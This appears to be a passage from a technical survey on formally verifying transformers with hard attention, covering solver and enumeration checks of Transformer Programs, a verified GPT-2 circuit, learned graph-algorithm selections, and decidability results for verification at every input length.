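These counterexamples led to the retraining on larger counts, which made all five seeds correct on the whole domain. Their correctness was checked by running the hard networks, not by a solver proof.

Reading the repaired program would not have inspired much confidence. On seven copies of 4, one of the retrained networks computes the count, 7, and also the sum of the counts at all matching positions, 49. The classifier adds up these contributions to the scores for six and seven:

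| Contribution | Score for "six" | Score for "seven" |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count of seven alone favours the answer six, and only the sum of counts reverses this. The network is correct on the whole domain, but this is hard to see from the code without running it.

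In frequency ranking, a similar mechanism produces an error. On the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the original program returned 4, 4, 1. At the second output position, without one head's contribution, the correct symbol, 3, scored slightly higher than 4, at 15.894 to 15.797. That head correctly counted four 4s, but its count lowered the score of 3 by 8.584 and that of 4 by only 1.445, so the program returned 4. A network retrained on more ties made a different mistake on the same input, returning 4, 1, 1. Each program has 96 attention and feed-forward components and more than 2,000 lines of Python. Lee and colleagues could trace single errors through this code but did not recover the full ranking method.

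With the final recipe for sorting, one of five networks passed all 19,530 inputs, the only success in about 30 attempts. Those inputs are the entire domain, so the network is correct on every one, however many others failed. A test on a sample would be weaker evidence, because the best of so many runs might just have done well on that sample. Whether the recipe would work again is uncertain.

### When a solver is better than enumeration

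The double histogram task gives the only direct comparison. Lee and colleagues used Z3 to search for counterexamples to a program with a perfect test score, at increasing lengths. They count the start marker in the length, so a length of 7 means six ordinary symbols.

| Total length | Possible inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 46,656 | Z3 finished after 5,923 seconds and found no violation |
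| 8 | 279,936 | Z3 had not finished after eight hours; running the program on every input found no error |

At length 7, Z3 took about 0.13 seconds per possible input. Enumeration is faster if the program processes a six-symbol string in less time than that, and a network of this size probably needs much less. At length 8, Z3 had already used 0.10 seconds per possible input when it reached the eight-hour limit. Lee and colleagues do not report how long enumeration takes.

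Each additional symbol multiplies the work of enumeration by six. Z3's time grew by a factor of at least 4.9, and its run did not finish. These figures are therefore no evidence that Z3 would become faster than enumeration on longer inputs. However, they come from one program and one encoding, and another encoding might do better.

Neither method covered all the string lengths in this program's training data. The data included strings of eight symbols, of which there are about 1.7 million, but the check stopped at seven symbols.

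A solver can beat enumeration when one deduction settles many inputs at once. In the case of the missing histogram label, once the constraints show that the classifier can never output "seven", every string of seven equal symbols is a counterexample, whatever the attention heads do. Eliminating keys by bounds would work the same way, since it settles a selection for a whole set of inputs. But the heads in a Transformer Program match symbols exactly, and the classifier adds up contributions from dozens of components. Changing one symbol can alter many of these contributions at once, so there are few large groups of inputs that a solver can settle together.

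The bracket tasks have the longest inputs, with 15 brackets each. With one type of bracket there are only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ strings, which are easy to enumerate. With two types there are $4^{15}$, or about a billion, so a solver might have had an advantage over enumeration, but Z3 reached its time limit on the six-layer network for this task. Ordinary testing had already shown that this network failed on about one test string in 29.

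The solver helped find errors in the domains that Lee and colleagues checked, but enumerating the inputs could also have settled everything the solver proved there. Continuous inputs cannot be enumerated, so an exact check has to reason about whole regions of the input space. These experiments do not test that case because Transformer Programs read only symbols.

### A GPT-2-scale circuit with fixed attention rules

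Somani also works with a finite list of inputs, but starts from a much larger network. He verifies only a circuit, which is a few components and the connections between them, with everything else set to zero. His tasks are also narrow. For example, the quote-closing circuit only has to score the correct closing quote token, single or double, higher than the other.

He first tried the method on a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, where each task had 128 inputs. He checked four properties:

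- The circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program on every listed input.
- Changes that should not matter for the task do not change the decision.
- Each connection is necessary, in the sense that removing it changes the decision on at least one input.
- The decision survives any small change to the final internal vector, just before the output scores.

In this model, program heads cut the encoding from about 66,000 to 31,000 assertions per connection. Somani extracted the circuit again after installing the program heads, so the two circuits have different shapes and only the number of assertions per connection is comparable. The neural heads used sparsemax attention, so this reduction does not measure what switching to argmax would achieve. A learned argmax head would remove the sparsemax weights but keep the query-key product, whereas a program head removes both.

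**Getting the network to use the program.** After installing program heads in the small model, Somani retrained it to restore its accuracy, but the model learned to bypass the program. Penalties for bypassing made the replaced heads matter individually, but part of the mechanism then moved to another head, which he also had to replace.

At GPT-2 scale, even these penalties failed. After retraining, the network's decisions were correct, but removing both program heads together changed none of them, because the network already had another way to get the answer. Before any such retraining, it still chose the right quote on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts with the two corresponding heads removed.

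Somani therefore froze all parameters outside the program heads and trained only the matrices that carry information through those heads. These matrices have no effect once the heads are removed, so training them cannot create a new bypass. The old bypass remains, since the final network still makes 1,256 decisions correctly with both program heads removed.

**The verified circuit.** The final circuit's three connections run from the word vectors to the first feed-forward block, from that block to one program head, and from that head to the output scores. The circuit passed all four checks on the 1,280 prompts, half of which need a single quote and half a double quote. Removing any one connection made the circuit wrong on 640 prompts.

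The whole check took 66.61 seconds because the circuit reduces to plain arithmetic once the prompt is fixed. The program head's selection is then a constant, and the verifier uses exact fractions to determine the sign of each LeakyReLU input. Preparing the circuit took about 16 seconds and processing the 1,280 prompts took about 51, with no measurable time spent on solver search. An earlier version that gave the solver every intermediate variable took about 494 seconds to build the formulas for one prompt, which would come to more than a week for all 1,280.

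Only the fourth property covers infinitely many cases, and a formula settles it. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct token's score, and let $u$ and $u'$ be the output vectors of the correct and the wrong token. If every entry of the final internal vector may change by at most $\epsilon$, the lead can shrink by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |u_i - u'_i|$. The decision is therefore safe whenever

$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_i - u'_i|}.$$

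The smallest of these limits over all prompts was 0.01515, above the target of 0.01. The changes occur after the attention head, so they cannot alter a selection. This result therefore does not show how hard attention behaves when its own inputs vary continuously.

Somani agrees that enumeration is enough to compare the decisions on 1,280 listed prompts, but argues that the framework also provides witnesses for the necessary connections, a safe range for continuous changes, and a traceable path from the stored weights to exact arithmetic. Running the circuit with each connection removed could also produce the witnesses, so the safe range is the only result that could not be obtained from a list of runs.

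The proof covers a circuit that Somani built, in which a fixed rule chooses the attention positions. It does not cover a learned argmax head or the whole model. Somani used all 1,280 prompts to build the circuit, so the result does not show that it works on other prompts. He also reports a short artificial input outside that set on which it fails.

Somani's earlier attempts suggest that this restriction matters. He searched for existing circuits and tested them on fresh prompts. A quote circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 prompts. A bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only because it kept all 144 attention heads. Three rounds of searching found no small bracket circuit that was exact on fresh prompts, and Somani has not verified a bracket circuit at this scale.

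### Learned selections that fit in a finite table

When a network has few internal states, researchers can check its possible steps instead of its possible inputs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this for networks they trained to run graph algorithms. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and the training data included the correct intermediate states of each algorithm. On test graphs with up to 1,600 nodes, the networks made no errors on any of six algorithms, averaged over five seeds.

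Each node reads one message per head and all states come from a fixed set, so one can list every possible update. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova say that two node states and two edge states are enough for breadth-first search. A node's next state then depends only on its own state, the sender's state and the state of the edge between them, which have at most eight combinations. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared the possible updates with those of the textbook algorithm.

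The attention scores need a separate check. In shortest-path search, for instance, a node should use edge lengths only to choose between neighbours whose states make them equally good candidates. The network marks the incoming edge with the best number and adds this mark to that edge's key. The design doesn't guarantee that the mark raises the attention score, so training could have produced a head in which the mark has no effect or lowers the score. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked the combinations of states and confirmed that the trained heads use the mark as intended.

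Neither check depends on the number of nodes, so together they show that the network follows the algorithm on graphs of any size. They also cover arbitrary real edge lengths, at least in exact arithmetic, because the lengths affect a selection only through their order. This is an exact check of learned hard attention with real-valued inputs, but it was done by hand, without a solver.

The approach relied on training with the intermediate states. Training without them was tested only on breadth-first search, and no network reached a perfect validation score. In the experiments, the number of steps was set by the textbook algorithm rather than by the networks.

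Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, automated a check of this kind and trained with only the final answers as supervision. The task is to decide whether one person is another's ancestor, given statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". A frozen language model reads the statements, and a small network chains the facts.

The small network stores three bits for every pair of names in the text, and each bit has its own learned test. In each loop, the network turns on a bit for the pair $(a, b)$ if, for some item $k$, both $(a, k)$ and $(k, b)$ pass that bit's test. For example, $a$ is an ancestor of $b$ if $a$ is an ancestor of $k$ and $k$ is an ancestor of $b$. The tests are hard from the start and are trained with straight-through gradients. The network only records that a suitable item exists, so it needs no tie rule, unlike argmax attention, which copies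 from a winning position.

A test starts with a learned number that depends on the kind of pair and adds a non-negative weight for each bit that is already on. It passes if the total is above zero. There are only a few kinds of pair and eight combinations of three bits, so one can tabulate every possible outcome. Two finite checks on this table determine whether the network ever wrongly answers yes and whether it always answers yes in time when it should.

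Of 28 training runs, 23 learned the task, and the checks proved all 23 correct on inputs of every size. The proofs assume that no one is their own ancestor, that each statement and question names two different people, and that the language model has read the sentences correctly. The proof assistant Lean also checked the argument for nine of the runs, starting from a table computed outside Lean. Every relevant test was at least 0.0006 from its threshold, so smaller rounding errors could not change an outcome.

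Testing could easily have missed the fault in one of the five rejected runs. The network followed a chain of parents step by step, so it needed $2k$ loops for a chain of $k$ statements. It was right on all 3,000 random test cases when Mohsenvand let it run until nothing changed, but wrong on four of them with the number of loops that the deployed network would use. The check rejected it because it was too slow on chains of four statements or more.

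### Continuous inputs

A short search found no MILP check of a trained argmax transformer on continuous inputs, but one may exist. Somani lists hard selection with mixed-integer verification as future work.

Several published checks come close to verifying a trained network with argmax attention on continuous inputs. *Are Transformers More Robust?* used an integer program to verify a trained attention network on continuous driving data, but the network uses sparsemax instead of argmax. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked learned hard selections, but those selections receive only the results of comparisons between real numbers, not the numbers themselves. Ataei certifies attention over continuously varying tokens, but the attention is softmax.

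For a single head with a fixed query, Ataei's proof suggests how easy the argmax case should be. Let $s_j$ be the score of position $j$ and $h_j$ the output coordinate of interest in its value. The softmax output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0.$$

Each term depends on only one token, so if the tokens vary independently, one can maximise each term separately. The largest possible output is then the $\lambda$ at which these maxima add up to zero.

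Argmax allows the same separation with linear programs, provided linear inequalities bound each token's variation. Position $j$ can win if its score is at least the lowest possible score of every rival, since the rivals can all take their lowest scores at once. So for each $j$, one maximises $h_j$ under this one extra condition, then takes the largest result. For example, suppose the first key has a score $a$ between 0 and 2 and a value of $5 - a$, and the second has a score between 1 and 3 and a value of 1. The first key can win only if $a \ge 1$, so the head's output is at most 4. Ignoring the selection would give a bound of 5. This method follows from standard linear programming and needs no 0/1 variables.

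The separation fails in the second layer, where the vectors at different positions can depend on the same tokens. The solver then can't minimize each rival's score independently and has to handle the selections jointly. An experiment on one head would therefore reveal little about how much computation a MILP check needs. The smallest informative test would have two layers and learned queries that do not depend on the input, so all scores would stay linear in the solver's variables.

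## Verification for inputs of every length

A MILP or SMT encoding creates separate variables for each position, so it fixes the number of positions in advance. For example, Z3's proof about the double histogram program covers only strings of six symbols. A proof that covers every length has to treat the network as a rule that works the same way on any string. This is possible in principle for unique-hard attention over tokens, because each such network is equivalent to a formula in a logic that algorithms can analyse. But the analysis can take an enormous amount of computation in the worst case, and for attention that averages, no algorithm can decide every case.

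Suppose the network accepts or rejects each string according to one output at the last position. The basic question is whether it accepts any string at all, and checking many other properties reduces to answering this question. For example, to prove that a network never accepts a string with some fault, one combines it with a check for the fault and shows that the combined network accepts no string.

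### Star-free languages and temporal logic

In this field, a language is a set of strings. Regular expressions describe languages by combining symbols with union, concatenation and the star, which repeats a piece any number of times, so $(ab)^*$ contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. A language is star-free if it can be described without the star, using complement ("every string except these") instead. For example, $(ab)^*$ is star-free because a string of a's and b's belongs to it exactly when it doesn't start with b, doesn't end with a, and contains neither aa nor bb. No star-free expression describes $(aa)^*$, the set of strings of a's with even length.

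Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes exactly the star-free languages. An LTL formula is true or false at each position of a string. The formula $Q_a$ is true at every position where the symbol is $a$. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has two operators that refer to other positions. The formula "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" is true if $\psi$ was true at some earlier position and $\varphi$ was true at every position in between. "Until" is defined the same way for later positions. I write $P\psi$ for the special case of "since" that only requires $\psi$ to have been true at some earlier position. A string belongs to a formula's language if the formula is true at the string's last position.

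Take strings of a's, b's and c's and the property that every a is later followed by a b. Looking back from the last position, this means that the last symbol is b, or that it is c and either only c's have come since the most recent b or there was no earlier a or b at all:

$$Q_b \lor \Big(Q_c \land \big((Q_c \text{ since } Q_b) \lor \neg P(Q_a \lor Q_b)\big)\Big).$$

One attention head can check the same property. Each position attends only to earlier positions, a and b score 1, c scores 0, and ties go to the rightmost position. The head therefore attends to the most recent a or b, if there is one. The network accepts if the last symbol is b, or if it is c and the head does not attend to an a. On acbcc, the last position attends to the b, so the network accepts. On bac, it attends to the a, so the network rejects.

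### Translating attention into formulas and back

Yang and colleagues proved more generally that unique-hard transformers without position embeddings recognize exactly the star-free languages, leaving aside the empty string, when their masks are strict, meaning that no position attends to itself. Their proof uses an intermediate step, B-RASP, a small programming language whose variables are true or false at each position. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* translates networks into formulas directly.

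The translation works because a unique-hard head copies one vector and never blends several. With $k$ tokens, only $k$ different vectors can enter the first layer, however long the string is. After one head, a position's vector depends only on its old vector and the copied one, if any, which allows at most $k(k+1)$ vectors. For each layer and each possible vector $v$, one can therefore write a formula $\varphi_v$ that is true exactly where the layer outputs $v$. Under the rightmost rule, a position with vector $u$ copies vector $w$ from an earlier position exactly when

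$$\varphi_u \land \Big(\textit{lower}\ \text{ since }\ \big(\varphi_w \land \neg P\,\textit{higher}\big)\Big).$$

Here *lower* means that a position's vector scores below $w$ for the query from $u$, and *higher* means that it scores above $w$. Each is a finite list of earlier formulas joined by "or". In the example, only c scores below b and nothing scores above it, so the formula for a c that reads a b is $Q_c \land (Q_c \text{ since } Q_b)$. A score table again gives the product of queries and keys.

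*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* proves that every entry of a vector needs only polynomially many bits in the size of the network, so at most exponentially many vectors can occur, and the formula is at most exponentially large. Scores may exceed this bit bound, but they only rank positions and never become part of a vector. Counting possible copying histories instead of vectors would suggest a doubly exponential formula, because the number of histories roughly squares with each layer, but many histories lead to the same vector.

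Conversely, to turn a formula into a network, one starts with its innermost parts and works outwards, storing the truth value of each part as a 0 or 1. "And" is computed as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$. For "$\varphi$ since $\psi$", a head attends to the most recent position where $\psi$ is true or $\varphi$ is false, and copies the value of $\psi$ from there. If it copies a 1, $\psi$ was true there and $\varphi$ has held ever since. If it copies a 0, $\varphi$ was false there, so no earlier occurrence of $\psi$ can make the formula true. If no such position exists, $\psi$ is false everywhere the head can attend, so 0 is again correct. The network is only polynomially larger than the formula.

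Changing the theorem's assumptions changes which languages the network can recognize. Yang and colleagues show that if positions may attend to themselves, the network cannot distinguish ab from aab. Position embeddings make the network more powerful; with embeddings that mark each position as odd or even, it can recognize $(aa)^*$. The theorem does not cover the Transformer Programs from earlier sections in their current form, because they store the position as a variable with a fixed number of values, and some of their heads count.

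### Nearest and farthest matches

Yang and colleagues' result needs the right tie rule. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, show that some combinations of mask and tie rule are strictly weaker:

| Positions a head can attend to | Tie rule | Tied position it reads | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Rightmost | Nearest | All star-free languages |
| Later | Leftmost | Nearest | All star-free languages |
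| Earlier | Leftmost | Farthest | LTL with only $P$ |
| Later | Rightmost | Farthest | LTL with only the mirror image of $P$ |

With a mask that allows only earlier positions, the rightmost rule can imitate the leftmost one. One head marks every position that has a match somewhere before it. The leftmost match is then the only unmarked match, so a second head can attend to it. The leftmost rule cannot imitate the rightmost one. To read the symbol just before it, position 2 must match position 1. But position 3 then matches position 1 too, and the leftmost rule selects that match instead of position 2.

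With the weaker rule, no network of any size can express the property that every a is later followed by a b. With only $P$ available, each statement of the form "$\psi$ has happened before" can change only once, from false to true. On the string ababab..., however, the answer must change with every symbol, even if a final c follows.

PyTorch's argmax breaks ties to the left, so a network with a causal mask and no position information uses the weaker rule by default. Jerad and colleagues combine their result with earlier work to show that future-masked softmax transformers with fixed precision are exactly as expressive as networks that use this rule. They suggest that this helps explain why trained transformers struggle with the flip-flop task, where the network must recall the most recently written symbol.

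### Why small networks can be so hard to check

Algorithms for LTL can decide whether some string satisfies a formula, using memory polynomial in the formula's length. The formula can be exponentially larger than the network, so the whole check needs at most exponential memory. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory, so no method can do fundamentally better. This rules out a polynomial-time method without relying on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP. Deciding whether two networks accept the same strings is equally hard.

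The upper bound holds for arbitrary rational weights, with either tie-breaking rule, and with strict masking or no masking. The lower bound holds even with small fixed-precision integers and when every head reads from the nearest match among earlier positions.

The difficulty comes from counters. Suppose a string consists of numbered cells, each with a four-bit number, a symbol and a marker:

$$0000\,a\,\#\;0001\,b\,\#\;0010\,a\,\#\;\cdots\;1111\,b\,\#$$

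At each marker, an attention head reads the previous marker, and the network checks that the number has increased by one. For $N$-bit numbers, the network's size grows polynomially in $N$, but the shortest string it accepts has $2^N$ cells.

If the numbers start again from zero after the last cell, the string forms rows of $2^N$ cells. A head can find the most recent cell with the same number, which is the cell directly above in the previous row, so the network can compare each row with the one before. For instance, it might accept only strings whose rows are binary numbers with $2^N$ digits that count up by one from all zeros to all ones. That takes $2^{2^N}$ rows. With $N = 5$ there are 32 cells per row and about 4.3 billion rows, so the shortest accepted string has nearly a trillion symbols.

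No feasible amount of testing would find that string, and a solver check at every length up to a million would also miss it. But this worst case was built by hand, and the proof gives no evidence that training produces such counters. The paper proposes looking for kinds of networks that cannot contain them. Heads that read the farthest match are a step toward this. Their formulas need only $P$ or its mirror image, which lowers the problem's complexity to NEXPTIME, the class of problems where one can confirm a "yes" answer in exponential time.

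### Position numbers and averages

A unique-hard network can compare rows of enormous but fixed width. If the rows can grow without limit, whether a network accepts at least one input becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers correctly for every network. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove this for encoders with average-hard attention, no masks, and scores that pass through a small ReLU network. The embedding gives each position its number $i$ and the sum $0 + 1 + \dots + i$.

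The proof arranges the string as a triangle, with one tile in row 0, two in row 1, and so on. The network computes each tile's row and column from the position numbers. A tile at position $k$ in row $i$ has its lower neighbour at position $k + i + 1$, so a head can find that neighbour and check whether the two tiles fit together. Whether some triangle satisfies all the rules is undecidable, because rows of unlimited width can record the steps of a computer with unlimited memory. The result still holds if the precision grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

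Sälzer and colleagues also identify two restrictions that make the problem decidable. The first is a maximum string length $n$. The problem is then NP-complete if input size is measured by $n$ itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured by the number of digits in $n$, since a seven-digit limit allows strings of millions of symbols.

The other is fixed-width arithmetic, where every number has the same limited number of bits. If the position embedding is also periodic, any network that accepts a string accepts one of at most exponential length, because one can cut pieces out of a longer string without changing the result. The problem is therefore in NEXPTIME for both softmax and average-hard attention. With arbitrary position embeddings, it remains decidable and is NEXPTIME-hard. These bounds do not contradict the EXPSPACE result, because Sälzer and colleagues' encoders have no masks and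 average over ties, so they cannot look up the nearest earlier match and compare one row with the next indefinitely.

Averaging alone, with no position information at all, is enough to make the problem undecidable again when precision is unbounded. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, use heads in which all scores are equal, so that softmax and average-hard attention coincide. Such heads can multiply. Take a string of ten positions with three a's and two b's. A first layer averages the a's and gives every position the value 0.3. A ReLU keeps this value at the b's and sets it to 0 elsewhere, and a second layer averages again:

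$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{10} = 0.06 = \frac{3 \times 2}{10^2}.$$

Two layers can therefore test quadratic equations between symbol counts. For example, a network could accept exactly the strings whose symbol counts $x$ and $y$ satisfy $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$ with $y \ge 1$, and the shortest such string has almost two billion symbols. Systems of quadratic equations can express any polynomial equation, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

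| Attention | Position information | Precision | Does the network accept any string? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard, nearest match | Strict masks | Any rational weights | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique-hard, farthest match | Strict masks | Any rational weights | In NEXPTIME |
| Average-hard, ReLU in the scores | Unbounded position numbers | Unbounded or logarithmic | Undecidable |
| Average-hard or softmax, two layers | None | Unbounded or logarithmic | Undecidable |
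| Average-hard or softmax | Periodic embedding | Fixed | In NEXPTIME |

For verification at every length, whether attention copies or averages vectors matters more than whether it uses argmax or softmax, because averaging produces new values as the string grows, while copying keeps the set of possible vectors finite even with exact arithmetic.

### Programs that count

The only tool described here for verifying behavior on inputs of unbounded length handles a different model, the language C-RASP. Its basic operation counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition, and programs can add, subtract and compare these counts. For example, a program can recognize balanced brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two totals are equal at the end.

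C-RASP models softmax transformers that have limited precision everywhere except inside attention. It can test whether a string has more a's than b's, which no unique-hard transformer can do for all lengths. But it cannot express flip-flop, which is easy for a unique-hard head that reads the nearest match.

Researchers use C-RASP mainly to predict which tasks a transformer can learn from short strings and then perform on longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers trained by an idealized procedure generalize in this way on C-RASP languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test for whether a regular language belongs to C-RASP. In its experiments, transformers generalized reliably on the languages in C-RASP, but on the others their accuracy collapsed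 beyond the training length.

Even so, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a C-RASP program accepts any string. Two levels of nested counting are enough, because they can express multiplication. Consider

$$xxx\;\;zzz\,y\,www\,v\;\;zzz\,y\,www\,v.$$

The program checks that at every y the z's outnumber the w's by the number of x's, and that at every v there are as many z's as w's. Each block must then contain three z's, so the two y's and three x's require six z's in total. It follows that no algorithm can compute from a program's size how long the training strings must be to guarantee success on all longer strings.

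The problem becomes decidable if programs can only test whether counts reach fixed thresholds, which corresponds to transformers that also round inside attention. The shortest accepted string is then at most exponentially long in the size of the program. A program that accepts only strings with exactly a million a's reaches this bound, because writing the number takes only seven digits.

### Model checking and local search

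Jiang and colleagues verify C-RASP programs by translating them into Lustre, a language for embedded control software. Each Lustre variable is an endless stream of values, and a program can refer to a variable's previous value. A count becomes a running total, which is the previous total plus 1 if the condition holds now. The model checker Kind 2 then tries to prove that a statement is true at every point of the stream. It can use induction, showing that the statement holds at the start and that one more symbol cannot make it false, which proves it for strings of every length. If the statement is false, Kind 2 can return a string that violates it. This lets the tool check whether a program accepts every string, or whether two programs accept the same strings.

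The programs come from simulated annealing, a form of local search. It changes one rule at a time, keeps every improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse program to escape a local optimum. The search scores programs by penalizing errors heavily and program size lightly. For each of 18 languages, Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 labelled strings of up to 100 symbols, holding back a fifth for testing. For 13 languages, the search found a program that made no errors on the training or test strings. No search took longer than about 90 seconds.

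They then combined search with verification. Given a correct program, the tool looks for a smaller equivalent one, and each counterexample from Kind 2 becomes a new example for the search. Within the limit of 300 seconds this succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages. A selection:

| Language | Rounds | Search time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's, no other symbol | 4 | 1.0 s | 10.0 s |
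| Majority | 9 | 4.8 s | 19.9 s |
| Balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 s | 41.7 s |
| Equal blocks of a's, b's and c's | 22 | 88.7 s | 42.4 s |
| Brackets nested at most 2 deep | 27 | 63.9 s | 90.8 s |
| Brackets nested at most 3 deep | 12 | No result | No result |

A second task was to fit labelled examples while accepting only strings that a given program allows. This succeeded for 11 languages. Useful proofs about small programs are evidently possible despite undecidability, but failures began at modest sizes.

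These proofs depend on the specification being correct. The paper defines majority as at least as many a's as b's, but its printed program accepts strings with at least as many b's as a's. A transformer proved equivalent to that program would have the same error.

Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols. On even-length strings of a's, a transformer reached 69.4% accuracy at the training lengths after 18 minutes, while the search found a correct program in 1.6 seconds. The comparison favours the search because its language has a built-in test for odd and even positions. More importantly, Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations into C-RASP start from idealized networks and give no usable way to convert a trained network.

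They also consider B-RASP a poor model of real transformers, because it can express tasks such as flip-flop that transformers do not learn efficiently. That objection does not apply when the deployed network uses argmax. A stream program could represent such a network directly by adapting the left-to-right scan from the SMT encoding. For each possible query vector, one variable holds the best-scoring vector so far. A new vector replaces it if its score is higher or, under the rightmost rule, if the scores tie. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a first-layer head needs at most 50 such variables, and a head in the next layer needs up to 2,550. Each variable has finitely many possible values, so a complete model checker would eventually finish, unlike with C-RASP. This construction follows from standard methods, and nobody seems to have tried it on a trained network.
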